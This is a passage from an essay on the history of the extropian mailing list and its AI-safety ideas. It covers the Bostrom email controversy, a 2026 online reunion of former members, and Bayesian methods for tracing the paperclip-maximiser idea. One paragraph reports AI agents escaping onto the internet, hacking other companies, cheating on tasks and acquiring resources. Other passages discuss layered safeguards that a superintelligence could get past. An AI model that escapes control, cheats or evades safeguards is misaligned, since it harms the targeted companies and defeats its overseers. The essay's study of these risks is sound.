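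The archive had mostly interested people who wanted to know who first thought of an idea. The episode led critics to search it for the attitudes behind the ideas too, and Gebru and Torres use the email as evidence for their account of eugenics. The email is relevant because Bostrom became the most influential academic in the field, and it shows what he was willing to write to other members. But a search for shocking messages will find some in any archive of 130,000 messages, and can't show how common they were. To learn that, someone would have to read a random sample and count both the racist messages and the objections to them.

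The email doesn't refute Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence, because whether a machine would keep its goals doesn't depend on his character. It matters more for his proposals about who should decide on humanity's behalf, because people have to trust the deciders' judgement.

### Where former members stood in 2026

In January 2026 Max More, Natasha Vita-More, Anders Sandberg and Yudkowsky met online to discuss AI. A transhumanist who describes himself as hardline pro-AI reported the conversation in Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). He thought it was like a revival of the old list, with the same people discussing the same issues.

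More and Yudkowsky had largely swapped sides since the 1990s. More, who had preferred augmenting humans to building independent AIs, now stressed the danger of not using human-level AI, because ageing would otherwise cause "the extinction of every person who's living". This wording blurs Bostrom's distinction between everyone now alive dying of old age and humanity dying out. More's argument is strongest for people who care mainly about those already alive.

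Yudkowsky argued that anyone who builds a superintelligence with present methods will kill everybody, because researchers don't understand language models well enough to control their goals. He now regards Friendly AI, his project from 2001, as a failure. He still wants governments to be ready to bomb rogue data centres, and proposed a global treaty committing the United States and China to this. If such a bombing started a conventional war and humanity survived, he would count it as a success.

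Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) present new evidence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describing how AI agents at OpenAI escaped onto the internet that summer and hacked other companies. Groups of agents cheated on tasks, acquired resources and investigated their own mortality. Den Otter predicted this kind of behaviour, and it makes loss of control harder to dismiss as science fiction. But people survived the escapes and could study them afterwards, so the escapes support the worry about control more than the certainty that everyone will die.

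Other participants in the reunion hoped that today's language models would help build a more transparent successor that reasons like a scientist. Such a successor would resemble the seed AI that Yudkowsky was designing in 2000. They also preferred a "Swiss cheese" approach to safety, in which several imperfect safeguards each catch failures that others miss. Like den Otter's voting Sysops, this works well only if the safeguards fail independently, and a superintelligence that understood them could look for a way past all of them at once.

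Sandberg's position is less clear, because the Mindplex article attributes most of these arguments to the group as a whole. His earlier work suggests that he takes the danger seriously but doesn't share Yudkowsky's certainty. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), which he wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Bostrom, concludes that an AI that only answers questions might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be dangerous.

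Vita-More observed that the four of them were good people who had known each other for decades, and said, "We're not aligned." The article treats this as a reason to accept some disagreement between humans and machines too. But the four have roughly equal power and none of them can do away with the others, which was Brown's reason for wanting a community of near-equals. Their friendship is little evidence of how people would fare with a much stronger mind that disagreed with them.

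### Telling influence from rediscovery

Even a famous idea like the paperclip maximiser is hard to trace. Yudkowsky wrote in March 2000 that an AI might destroy humans to manufacture shoes. By March 2003 he was writing to the list about an AI that made endless paperclips, and Bostrom published a paper with the same example that year. At the reunion, Sandberg and Yudkowsky each thought he might have been the first to suggest paperclips.

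A shared arbitrary detail is stronger evidence of influence than a shared general idea. Suppose a historian initially considers influence and independent invention equally likely. If a later writer makes a general point that 90 per cent of influenced writers and 60 per cent of independent ones would make, the chance of influence rises only from 50 to 60 per cent. If the writer instead repeats an odd detail that 30 per cent of influenced writers but only 0.3 per cent of independent ones would use, the chance rises to 99 per cent. Scholars reason the same way when they use shared mistakes to work out which medieval manuscript a scribe copied. The paperclip example therefore almost certainly spread from one person to the others, but the idea that an AI might kill people without hating them could easily have occurred to several people separately.

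Researchers could also look at people who had no contact with the list. Turing, Good and Ryan show that some of the main arguments could arise without it. Later cases are less clear, because anyone who felt uneasy about AI could find a ready-made argument in Bostrom's book. That book was already available when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, began to warn about AI in 2023 after seeing how good language models had become. Technical writing from the Soviet Union or Japan before 1991 would be a better test. If engineers there regularly predicted that machines would seek power or resist their makers, the extropians' arguments would probably have appeared even without the extropians.

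Someone could measure the effect on careers and money by asking a large sample of AI safety researchers what first convinced them, then checking their answers against dated emails, applications and grant records. The records matter because people tend to give too much credit to books that later became famous. Leike's thesis and Musk's donation already suggest that former list members brought researchers and money into the field sooner than they would otherwise have come, but don't show how much sooner.

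More's private copy of the list's first five years may be the most useful missing evidence. Those messages could show whether the main positions existed before Yudkowsky and Bostrom joined, and who held them. But historians would need the writers' permission, and the writers have more reason to refuse after what happened to Bostrom.
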